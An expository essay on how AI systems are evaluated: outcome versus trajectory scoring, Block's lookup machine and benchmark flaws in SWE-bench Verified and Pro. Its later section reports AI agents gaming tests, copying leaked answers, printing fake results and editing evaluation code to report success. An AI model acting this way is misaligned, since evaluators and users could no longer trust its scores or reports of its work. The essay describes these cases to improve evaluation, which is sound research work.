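# Evaluating machine intelligence beyond benchmarks, fluency and impact: how AI systems are judged by their trajectories

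## What an evaluation observes: outcomes, outputs and trajectories

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system does. Most people see the results as numbers, such as a percentage on a set of exam questions or a place in a ranking. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) defines evaluation more broadly, as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society in order to inform decisions about their use. Developers consult evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, and companies consult them when deciding whether to adopt one. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model if evaluation shows that the model has "high impact capabilities".

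Most scores depend only on the final answer, which a program compares with an answer key. The alternative is to also evaluate the steps the system took to reach that answer.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents an evaluation as a mapping E: X → Y, where X is the evidence available to the evaluator, Y is the range of possible judgements (scores, ranks, pass or fail, or a written diagnosis), and E is the procedure for getting from X to Y. In a school mathematics exam where the examiner sees only the final answer, X is that answer and E can be checking it against a list of correct answers. If pupils must show their working, X includes the working too, and E has to change because the examiner can't mark working with only a list of answers.

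For much of the history of AI, X was a label, a translation or a short answer. Once systems began to act through web browsers and other software, X could also include what the system observed, what it did, what changed as a result, how users replied and what resources it used. E must then specify which of these count. An evaluator might consider progress towards the goal, wasted effort, or whether the system detected its own mistakes.

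### The parts of a test

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text. An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a browser or a code editor, and chooses its next step based on the result of the last one. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that lets it act as an agent by supplying tools, instructions and rules for stopping. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together. A low score may therefore be due to the scaffold.

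A *benchmark* is a standard collection of tasks with a way of marking them. The *grader*, which does the marking, can be a program that looks for an exact match, a suite of software tests, a person or another language model. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often give it several attempts at each task.

An agent's run is a loop, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out step by step. The model writes some text, often including reasoning, and calls a tool. The tool runs. Its result, or an error message, goes back to the model as material for the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of all this:

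(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, rₙ, z)

Here r is a piece of reasoning (a "thought"), a is an action, o is the resulting observation, and z is the final submission. A model that answers a question without tools has no actions or observations, so its trajectory is just (r, z), a *reasoning trace* (also called a chain of thought) followed by an answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "externalized reasoning" for intermediate steps that a system records in a form others can inspect, whether as prose or as tool records.

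The *log* is the stored file of a run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what it can hold: the instructions, the model's text and tool calls, the tools' replies, timestamps, error codes and often the grade. A log therefore contains the trajectory and much of what a reader needs to understand it. Reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can still take work, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the company behind the model may each have added instructions.

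For agents, outputs also differ from outcomes. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The message is an output. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, so a careful grader checks the database. Suppose the agent first booked the wrong day, paid a fee to cancel, and then booked the right one. The message and final reservation may look the same as they would without the mistake, and the wasted fee appears only in the trajectory. Below, *outcome score* means any judgement based only on the final answer or the final state.

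### Two errors that cancel

A system asked to compute 12 × 15 might write "12 × 15 = 120 + 50 = 180". The plan is sound, since 12 × 10 is 120, 12 × 5 is 60, and the two add up to 180. But the system wrote 50 instead of 60, then added 120 and 50 to get 180 instead of 170. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct.

The outcome score is a pass. X is the number 180, the key has 180, and nothing else enters.

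A person reading the line sees a familiar method and a correct result. They may miss the 50, especially if they already know the right answer. Language models that act as graders can fail in the same way. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) illustrates this with two solutions whose reasoning the researchers had damaged while leaving the final answer correct. In one case, the grading model solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and overlooked the scrambled order of the steps. In the other, it went line by line, noted the reversed order and still justified giving full marks. Two selected cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a judge who is given the working may not use it.

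A step checker tests *step validity*, which is whether each step follows from what came before. It rejects both 12 × 5 = 50 and 120 + 50 = 180. But the results depend a lot on the checker's design. A checker that compares intermediate numbers with a model solution would flag the 50 but accept the 180, because 180 appears in the model solution. A checker that stops at the first mistake would never reach the second. All of these checkers have the same X but differ in E.

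Even a perfect step checker would not show how the model arrived at 180. The model may have memorised the product and not used the written sum at all. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from validity, because a model can write a correct derivation that it did not use, or accurately report flawed reasoning that it did use.

The example is a toy, but models do reach correct answers through bad working. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine correct-answer solutions from a small mathematics model whose training had rewarded only the final answer. They found 131 flaws of six kinds. Twenty-two were numerical coincidences, which the paper illustrates with simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. Another fifteen were errors that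 did not affect the requested answer, as when a solver finds x = −5 instead of 5 and the question asks only for |x|. The largest group, thirty-four, were steps such as dividing by x without first checking that x is not zero.

When a reasoning trace contains an error but ends in a correct answer, there is often still a valid argument for that answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 such traces. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that did not change the requested conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. That is too few to support a rate, but in both cases the error could not be detected from the final answer, so giving a monitor the answer key would not have helped. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which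 maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another, found that 79.6% of errors never connect to the final answer. A further 6.0% feed into the answer, but it still comes out right. The slip in 12 × 15 = 120 + 50 = 180 is of this kind. A checker that failed every trace containing a mistake would therefore mostly penalize errors that did not make the answer wrong.

### Recording a trajectory and scoring it

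Many agent benchmarks save the whole trajectory, including every click and command, but award a pass or fail based only on the final state. Xuan and colleagues classified a representative set of interactive benchmarks by kind of evidence and kind of judgement. The benchmarks clustered around task success, and few scored recovery from error or robustness.

Such a benchmark can show that an agent finishes the task, but not that it handles setbacks well. To show that, someone has to define what a recovery looks like in the record and then mark it. *Process-based evaluation* means evaluation that scores properties of the trajectory in this way, alone or together with the outcome. Some of the material it needs already exists, since evaluations routinely generate test logs, edited files and tool calls that the grader then ignores. Marking these records takes more work, creates new room for disagreement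 and gives a system something new to game.

Process-based evaluation is a wider category than interactive evaluation. Xuan and colleagues call a test interactive when the system operates in a loop with something outside itself, what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence matters to the judgement. Putting ten questions to a chatbot from a fixed script is not interactive, because its answers don't change the later questions. Tool calls are not enough either if the tool is only a hidden calculator that changes nothing the evaluator looks at. A chain of thought, however long, is not interactive because the model receives no response from outside itself. Checking the steps of 12 × 15 is therefore process-based but not interactive. A single web search can make a short task interactive if its result changes what the system faces next.

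The word "interactive" has no settled meaning in the field. Burden and colleagues use it only for tests in which a human guides the probing in real time, which would exclude most automated agent benchmarks.

### From a score to a claim

Suppose E returns a score of 80%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start with the most modest conclusion this might support, that the system would do about as well on new items from the same source. This conclusion is justified if the test items are independent of the model, which rules out using them in training, if they are drawn independently from one distribution, and if there are enough of them for the average to be a reasonable estimate. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

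Any conclusion that goes beyond the measurement itself needs added assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the added assumptions and I the inference. For example, a score on one set of photographs supports a conclusion about image classification in general only if one assumes that the set represents the wider task.

Kirgis and colleagues identify three inferences that people commonly draw about agents. The first, from score to ability, holds when the benchmark has *internal validity*, meaning that the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The score can be too high because the agent took a *shortcut*, satisfying the grader without exercising the ability, or too low because a tool was missing or a marking rule was too strict. The second inference, from ability to usefulness, needs *external validity*, meaning that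 the measured ability carries over to real use. An agent that really can write code that passes the tests may still write code that nobody can maintain. The third inference is from ability to safe use. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project, both of which receive an outcome score of zero.

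Whether a limitation of a test affects its internal or external validity depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose an agent runs out of its token budget before finishing a test of hacking skill. If the test is meant to measure hacking ability in general, the budget undermines its internal validity. If it is meant to measure this model with this scaffold and this budget, the score is accurate but may not apply to other setups. So it makes little sense to argue about whether a benchmark is valid before specifying what it is meant to measure. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms slightly differently, tying internal validity to the consistency of the measurement and external validity to how far it generalises.

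Kirgis and colleagues hold that evaluators need logs to check all three inferences. The case is strongest for internal validity, because a log can show the agent taking the shortcut. It is weaker for usefulness. A log may show an agent stuck on a pop-up window, which is a good hint about how it will do in an office, but the log only records what happened in the test.

### Why outcome scoring became standard

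Early AI research was ambitious but had no agreed way to measure progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. Such ambitions went unmet, funding fell, and the US defence research agency DARPA, one of the field's main funders, had to find a way to assess the work it funded. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which combines a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and unseen data for scoring them. Modern benchmarks keep that design and add a public leaderboard. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the framework to the mid-1980s and credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who worked on speech recognition and machine translation. The framework was partly a response to the criticism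 that the field had favoured glamorous theory over performance.

According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), efficient scoring meant that researchers no longer had to wait for infrequent formal evaluations. They could make a change, measure its effect, keep it if it helped and repeat, a routine known as hill climbing. Constant test conditions also made comparisons fair, since differences in scores could be attributed to the systems themselves. And a marking program judges the same answer the same way every time, which a human reader may not.

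Scoring only outcomes or outputs appealed to researchers in large part because it took little time or money. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a researcher could download older language tests such as SQuAD and GLUE to a laptop and run them in a few hours at most. That advantage has shrunk, even for tests that don't score trajectories. Running HELM, a broad suite of language tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Agent tests add long runs and simulated environments.

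Another argument for scoring outcomes, made by Anthropic, is that agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. Its guide therefore advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, and says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". The same guide tells teams to distrust a score until somebody has read some of the transcripts. This is consistent, because reading the path to check the grader is different from giving marks for the path. Despite their interest in trajectories, Xuan and colleagues agree that scoring the final answer may be cheaper, cleaner and easier to reproduce when the answer already contains the evidence a claim needs.

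Outcome scoring also appealed to researchers because it let them work without resolving the dispute over what intelligence is. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call benchmarking a "pragmatic bypass" around this dispute. People with incompatible theories could still agree on which system had scored higher.

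## Does intelligence depend on how an answer is produced?

Anyone who evaluates how a system reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves, needs a reason to think the process matters. Finding one reopens the dispute over what intelligence is, at least a little. One possible reason is that a correct answer reached in the wrong way is not intelligent at all. Another is that such an answer is a poor guide to what the system will do next. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first reason.

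### Turing's criterion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator only has to tell a machine from a person.

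The evidence X in Turing's test is a transcript of a conversation, which doesn't show how the answers were produced. Turing treated passing as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He granted that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does" and lose the game for that reason, so failing proves little. But he thought this objection didn't matter if a machine played well.

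Many readers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence as a kind of behaviour. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, argues that the standard readings are mistaken, and one passage of Turing's paper fits badly with the crudest of them. It compares the imitation game to an oral exam, used to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing expected follow-up questions to expose stored answers. He imagined asking a machine why its sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a spring day. If the machine kept giving good answers, he doubted that a critic would still attribute them to a simple trick, such as switching on a recording.

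### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an unintelligent machine that follow-up questions would not expose. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

Block first strengthened the criterion he was attacking. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and returning stock replies, and Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. So Block took the judge out. On the improved criterion, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say to it. His argument against this runs as follows:

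1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. In principle, a large team could list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and a machine could store the list.
3. The machine would then reply sensibly to anything. When the interrogator types A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second line, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds those that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth line, and so on.
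4. The machine is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", since the team thought of every reply.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how the replies come about.

Premise 1 depends on the test having a time limit, because the team can't know when to stop writing if the judge may go on for as long as they like. Block replies that people have a limit too, since no human could live long enough to pass a five-hundred-year test. An opponent can say that a person would keep going if lifespan and memory didn't prevent it, whereas the machine would reach the end of its list. Block accepts this but thinks the premise survives, because the opponent has to describe mechanisms inside the person to distinguish their ability from the limits on it, and a purely behavioural criterion was meant to do without those mechanisms.

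Premise 3 is also fairly safe. The team could write the list's answers in the voice of a castaway who has heard no news for decades, so the list wouldn't need to cover events after it was written.

### Could anyone build it?

Most of the problems are with premise 2. Block himself supposed that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation uses perhaps a hundred of them. That gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

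The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could survive. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and each word carries roughly 5 bits of information, so a conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second. Call this rate β. A conversation of t seconds can then go about 2<sup>βt</sup> different ways, and the machine needs storage for all of them. If it has radius r and holds α bits per unit of volume (with the constant for a sphere folded into α), the longest test it can pass is

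t = log₂(αr³) / β

Shieber chose a generous α of one bit per Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. At that density, a machine the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times larger would add less than a second, because the storage needed doubles every 0.06 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds.

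Block argues that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a physically impossible machine can be a fair counterexample to such a claim. Pruss (2024) describes a version of the machine that stores all the answers a person called Alice would give, and also grants that nobody could build it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, had already conceded the logical point. He proposed a slightly weaker standard, under which passing the Turing test gives statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, on weak assumptions about what can physically exist. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a questioner becomes confident of a claim by asking questions the other side can't predict.

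That standard rules out Block's machine. Anything that passes a long test within physical limits must compress, which means generating its replies from something much smaller than the list of all replies.

Block had considered a repair of this sort, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He objected, correctly, that this puts a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it accepts his point that process matters. Shieber adds that behaviour alone can show that the condition holds. The two positions are compatible, because intelligence may depend partly on process and a long, unpredictable conversation may still reveal enough about that process.

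Block also suggested ways to reduce the memory needed, such as running the test in Basic English, which has 850 words, or requiring the machine to do only as well as a bored and inattentive human. A smaller vocabulary barely helps, since by Shieber's formula halving the information per word only raises the limit from 37 seconds to 73. Block also proposed a hybrid that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. This is a more serious challenge to Shieber's argument, because his calculation covers only machines that rely entirely on memory.

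Compression doesn't amount to intelligence either. Shieber claims only to have removed Block's objection, and leaves open that another could succeed. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro applies the same reasoning to the language model Llama 3.1 70B. At about 140 gigabytes, the model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text it learned from, so it can't be a lookup table for all that text. But as Gilestro points out, gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, compresses text too and understands none of it, and a language model can still memorise particular passages and test questions.

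Block's machine is impossible to build for open conversation but easy to build for a fixed benchmark, because a thousand questions with one-word answers fit in a small file. A system that has stored the answers, for instance because the test leaked into its training data, can score 100% by lookup. Shieber's argument therefore applies only to tests whose questions the system could not have anticipated.

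### Is the machine really unintelligent?

Premise 4 rests on intuition. Block supports it with a story about a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he can play chess.

Block denies that every program exhibits only the intelligence of its programmers. He argues that if engineers build in general methods of learning and problem solving, the intelligence belongs to the machine, much as a child's intelligence belongs to the child. In the lookup machine, by contrast, a member of the team thought of each pun and put it on the tape.

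A more worrying objection is that Block's view is chauvinist, since it might lead people to deny intelligence to anything built differently from themselves. Block responds by imagining Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and enjoy their films, but whose psychology works differently. It would be absurd to conclude from this difference that they aren't intelligent. His view rules out certain kinds of process as sources of intelligent behaviour, such as looking up a stored reply, but doesn't require any particular one. He admits that he can't say what the missing "richness" of processing consists of, but thinks he doesn't have to, just as someone could see that a definition of life that made paper clips alive was wrong without having a better one.

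This result is much narrower than people sometimes assume. It doesn't support marking a system down because its steps don't look human. Block did suggest that a computer simulating all of a person's neurons might also lack intelligence, but Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far.

### "Capabilities, not processes"

Many AI researchers would prefer to judge intelligence without considering how an answer is produced. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out principles for defining artificial general intelligence, the first of which is to focus on capabilities, not processes. Under this principle, a system is judged by what it can do. Whether it thinks or understands as humans do is a separate question, and so is whether it is conscious, which there is no agreed way to measure.

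There is a good case that intelligence does not depend on how an answer is produced. If a system produces a valid proof of an open conjecture, the proof is valid however the system found it. Criteria based on process also have a poor record. Gilestro describes how researchers explained away the tool use of New Caledonian crows as instinct, then as conditioning, then as a specialised adaptation, changing the criterion each time the crows met it. He sees the same pattern when people say that language models only predict the next word. Neurons only pass on electrochemical signals, but we don't infer from this that brains can't reason. Gilestro asks sceptics to state in advance what evidence would change their minds, and to apply the same standard to humans and animals. This is a reasonable demand, and people who object that a model "doesn't really understand" usually don't meet it.

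But Gilestro does not want evaluators to ignore mechanism. He regards Turing's blindness to it as a useful corrective in 1950 that has since become a cost, because researchers can now partly inspect what happens inside a model. He would count both kinds of evidence, using Bayes' rule:

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) · P(I)

Here I is the hypothesis that the system is intelligent, B is its behaviour, and M is the evidence about its mechanism. He opposes letting M rule out I, whatever B is.

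His own example of a strong result shows why examining the process is still useful. In 2026, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think worked through 700 open conjectures from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced apparently new solutions to five that mathematicians checked and found correct. They could check the proofs without knowing where they came from, but this did not establish whether the agent had found them itself or partly reproduced them from its training data. The researchers scanned its reasoning traces to limit that risk.

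Kirgis and colleagues discuss the same position for agents under the slogan "a win is a win". On this view, finding an unforeseen shortcut to success is itself a capability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how agents work. Evaluators worried about costly actions or poor self-correction can test for those separately. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold, the environment or the model.

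Someone who judges intelligence by outcomes can reasonably reply that evaluators should make those small changes and count the wins again. The principle allows this, and it is probably the better test where the changes cost little to run. Kirgis and colleagues think an evaluator usually learns more from reading a small set of logs than from paying for further runs. That claim is about cost, and whether it is true will depend on the test. Repeated runs also cover only the changes someone has thought of, and evaluators can find changes to try by reading a log.

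### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) offers a different way to exclude the lookup machine. Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill on its own is a bad measure because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more practice. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

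intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much of the solution the system had to work out beyond what its training gave it. Block's machine scores zero because its tape already contains everything it needs.

Under this definition, intelligence depends on what went into the system beforehand rather than on the steps behind any particular answer. Two systems with identical trajectories can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a million times more practice. This is hard to measure because companies rarely disclose everything a model trained on, and the exact formula uses a notion of complexity that no program can compute in general. Chollet's ARC puzzles, and later ARC-AGI-3, approximate the idea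 with tasks meant to be unfamiliar.

### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues stay closer to the individual answer. They distinguish three ways of getting a question right:

- *Memorization* is reproducing a sequence of words almost exactly as the system saw it before. It tends to fail if the wording changes much. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof.
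- *Comprehension* is answering from learned associations that survive rewording, without working through steps. If Sammy wants to go where the people are, the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option.
- *Reasoning* is searching for a connection between the question and the answer through a chain of intermediate concepts. Their example is a question about the flaw in a study of early education, where the solver has to compare several possible flaws with the argument.

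They describe the search formally. Starting from an input x, the system passes through states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

and stops at the first k for which a test H(x, sₖ) shows that it has reached the goal. Having many steps is not enough. The system must choose each step fₜ in light of the state it has reached, and the stopping time k must depend on those states too. Someone who tries every code on a padlock from 0000 upwards stops when it opens, but never uses one failure to choose the next attempt, so only half of the definition applies. A detective who follows up a clue meets both conditions.

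They also use the definition to argue for written traces. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token has a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem is. If the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs.

How a system produces an answer depends on its history as well as the question. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to reason through the next problem, while the second can rely on something like "muscle memory".

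### Two hard cases, and Block's machine again

Some experts answer at once, as when a doctor recognises a rash or an accountant sees that 12 × 15 is 180. Neither is reasoning under this scheme, which seems correct, but both can still be intelligent. They may have reasoned hard years ago, and could do so again if the case were unusual. Chollet's definition suits these experts better because it locates intelligence in the learning. An evaluator who gave marks only for visible working would fail them, so a missing trace can't be treated as a lack of ability. The evaluator can instead use Turing's oral exam, changing the problem and checking whether the answers are still correct.

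Gilestro describes research by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular arithmetic, the kind used for adding hours on a clock. The networks first memorised their examples and then, with more training, developed a compact algorithm based on trigonometric identities. Humans don't add this way, but the algorithm is a proper method rather than a lookup table, and Block's Martian example suggests that its strangeness should not count against it. Nwadike and colleagues classify such delayed generalisation, known as grokking, as comprehension, which they define as factual association between tokens. That definition fits a trigonometric algorithm poorly, and their three-part scheme has no good place for a general method with a fixed number of steps.

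Block's machine poses the opposite problem, because the formal definition alone would count it as reasoning. The machine moves through a tree of conversations, its next step depends on its current position, and it stops when it finds a match. Nwadike and colleagues even give looking up a file on a computer as an example of search. Their verbal definition excludes the machine by requiring a chain of concepts, as does their separate category of memorization. But one cannot tell from the formula whether a given state represents a concept.

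### Process as evidence

These difficulties matter to anyone who holds that process is part of what makes behaviour intelligent, because they would need to say which processes qualify. Neither Block nor the three-part scheme does this for every case.

Evaluators can usually get by with a weaker claim, that process is evidence about future performance. Let S be a system's score, T its trajectories and F its success on some later task. The claim is that

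P(F | S, T) ≠ P(F | S)

or in words, that someone who has seen the trajectories will make a different forecast from someone who has seen only the score. No theory of intelligence is needed to predict that a model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes will also turn 16/62 into 1/2, when the answer is 8/31.

A supporter of "capabilities, not processes" can accept this, because evaluators are still forecasting a capability. The claim can also be tested. If marks for a trajectory predict later success no better than the score does, evaluators should stop awarding them for that purpose. The same standard applies to unfamiliar methods. If the trigonometric algorithm keeps working on new numbers, its strangeness is no reason to expect it to fail.

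Some features of a trajectory matter whether or not they predict anything. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat an agent that takes dangerous steps on the way to a correct result differently from one that doesn't. The flight-booking agent's customer has still lost the cancellation fee, even if the agent never repeats the mistake.

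## Benchmark scores and what the logs behind them show

A system can pass a fixed benchmark by looking up stored answers, as Block's machine would, and the answers to many benchmarks are online. Since 2024, researchers auditing popular tests have found models and agents using such answers. They have also found graders that fail correct work, so a flawed benchmark's scores may be too high or too low.

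### How a score comes to exceed ability

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included test items or their answers. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming problems. They found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between performance on the problems most similar to the training data and on those least similar. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because problems that appear often online may also be easier.

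An agent with a browser can look up the answers during the test instead of remembering them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases of this on AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research. The agents found the official answers in a research paper or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents noted in their reasoning that they had found an AI benchmark, and then copied from it. In hacking challenges, agents found blog posts containing the exact string they were meant to extract. In coding tests, some read the project's version history, which included the later fix.

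Agents have also taken shortcuts that don't involve finding the answer, such as writing programs that print plausible results to pass the tests. One agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but it read the result from a text file instead. Others have edited the evaluation code to report success.

An agent can pass a weak grader without doing anything clever. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) mentions an earlier audit which found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Some tasks require the agent to leave the database unchanged, and an agent that does nothing meets that requirement. A grader that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem is similarly weak, since it passes correct answers that have no valid proof.

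Logs record the actions a model takes to look up an answer or edit the grader. Contamination is harder to detect because a model can just write down a memorized answer, which may leave no trace in the log unless its output mentions this.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the developers addressed it. The agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, which is then run against hidden tests. Some of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

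Developers had written these tests to check their own fixes, and many were unfair to anyone who solved the problem differently. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that an agent could pass only by adding a warning message with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion it couldn't see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people examining each, and removed the 68.3% that at least one of them considered seriously flawed. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best scaffold, scored 33.2% on the new one.

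Scores could also have risen because the screening removed hard tasks. To check this, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them and compared scores within each group. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which contained the most tasks. This suggests that the discarded tasks were unfair rather than difficult. OpenAI also warned that models trained on public code had probably seen some of the tasks.

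SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of progress in AI coding. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would crash. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked fixes for three problems when the description covered only one.

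The auditors chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If passing those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

Some models did know details of the tasks that they hadn't been given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning trace shows it recalling that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models over as many as 15 turns to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from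 the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution when given only the task's identifier. These are selected examples, and they don't show how much memory raised the models' scores.

The two faults make each other worse. A narrow test penalises a model that works only from the description, while a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the function name the test requires. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

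OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human reviewer identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 in the public set, and a separate team of engineers identified 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports that an independent audit of the whole set classed 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

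Models had nevertheless gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may be good work, since a test that checks too little accepts both good and bad patches, but readers can't tell which ones from the score.

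Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published this finding without saying which tasks it had judged broken, so outsiders can't exclude those tasks and recompute the scores. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that covers the manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI and Anthropic already acknowledge part of the problem in their launch announcements, where both have added footnotes about memorisation to their coding scores.

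### What maintainers would merge

Even a fair test may accept code that a project wouldn't want. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review patches as they would in their normal work. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects and reviewed 296 patches written by AI and 47 written by the original developers, without knowing which were which.

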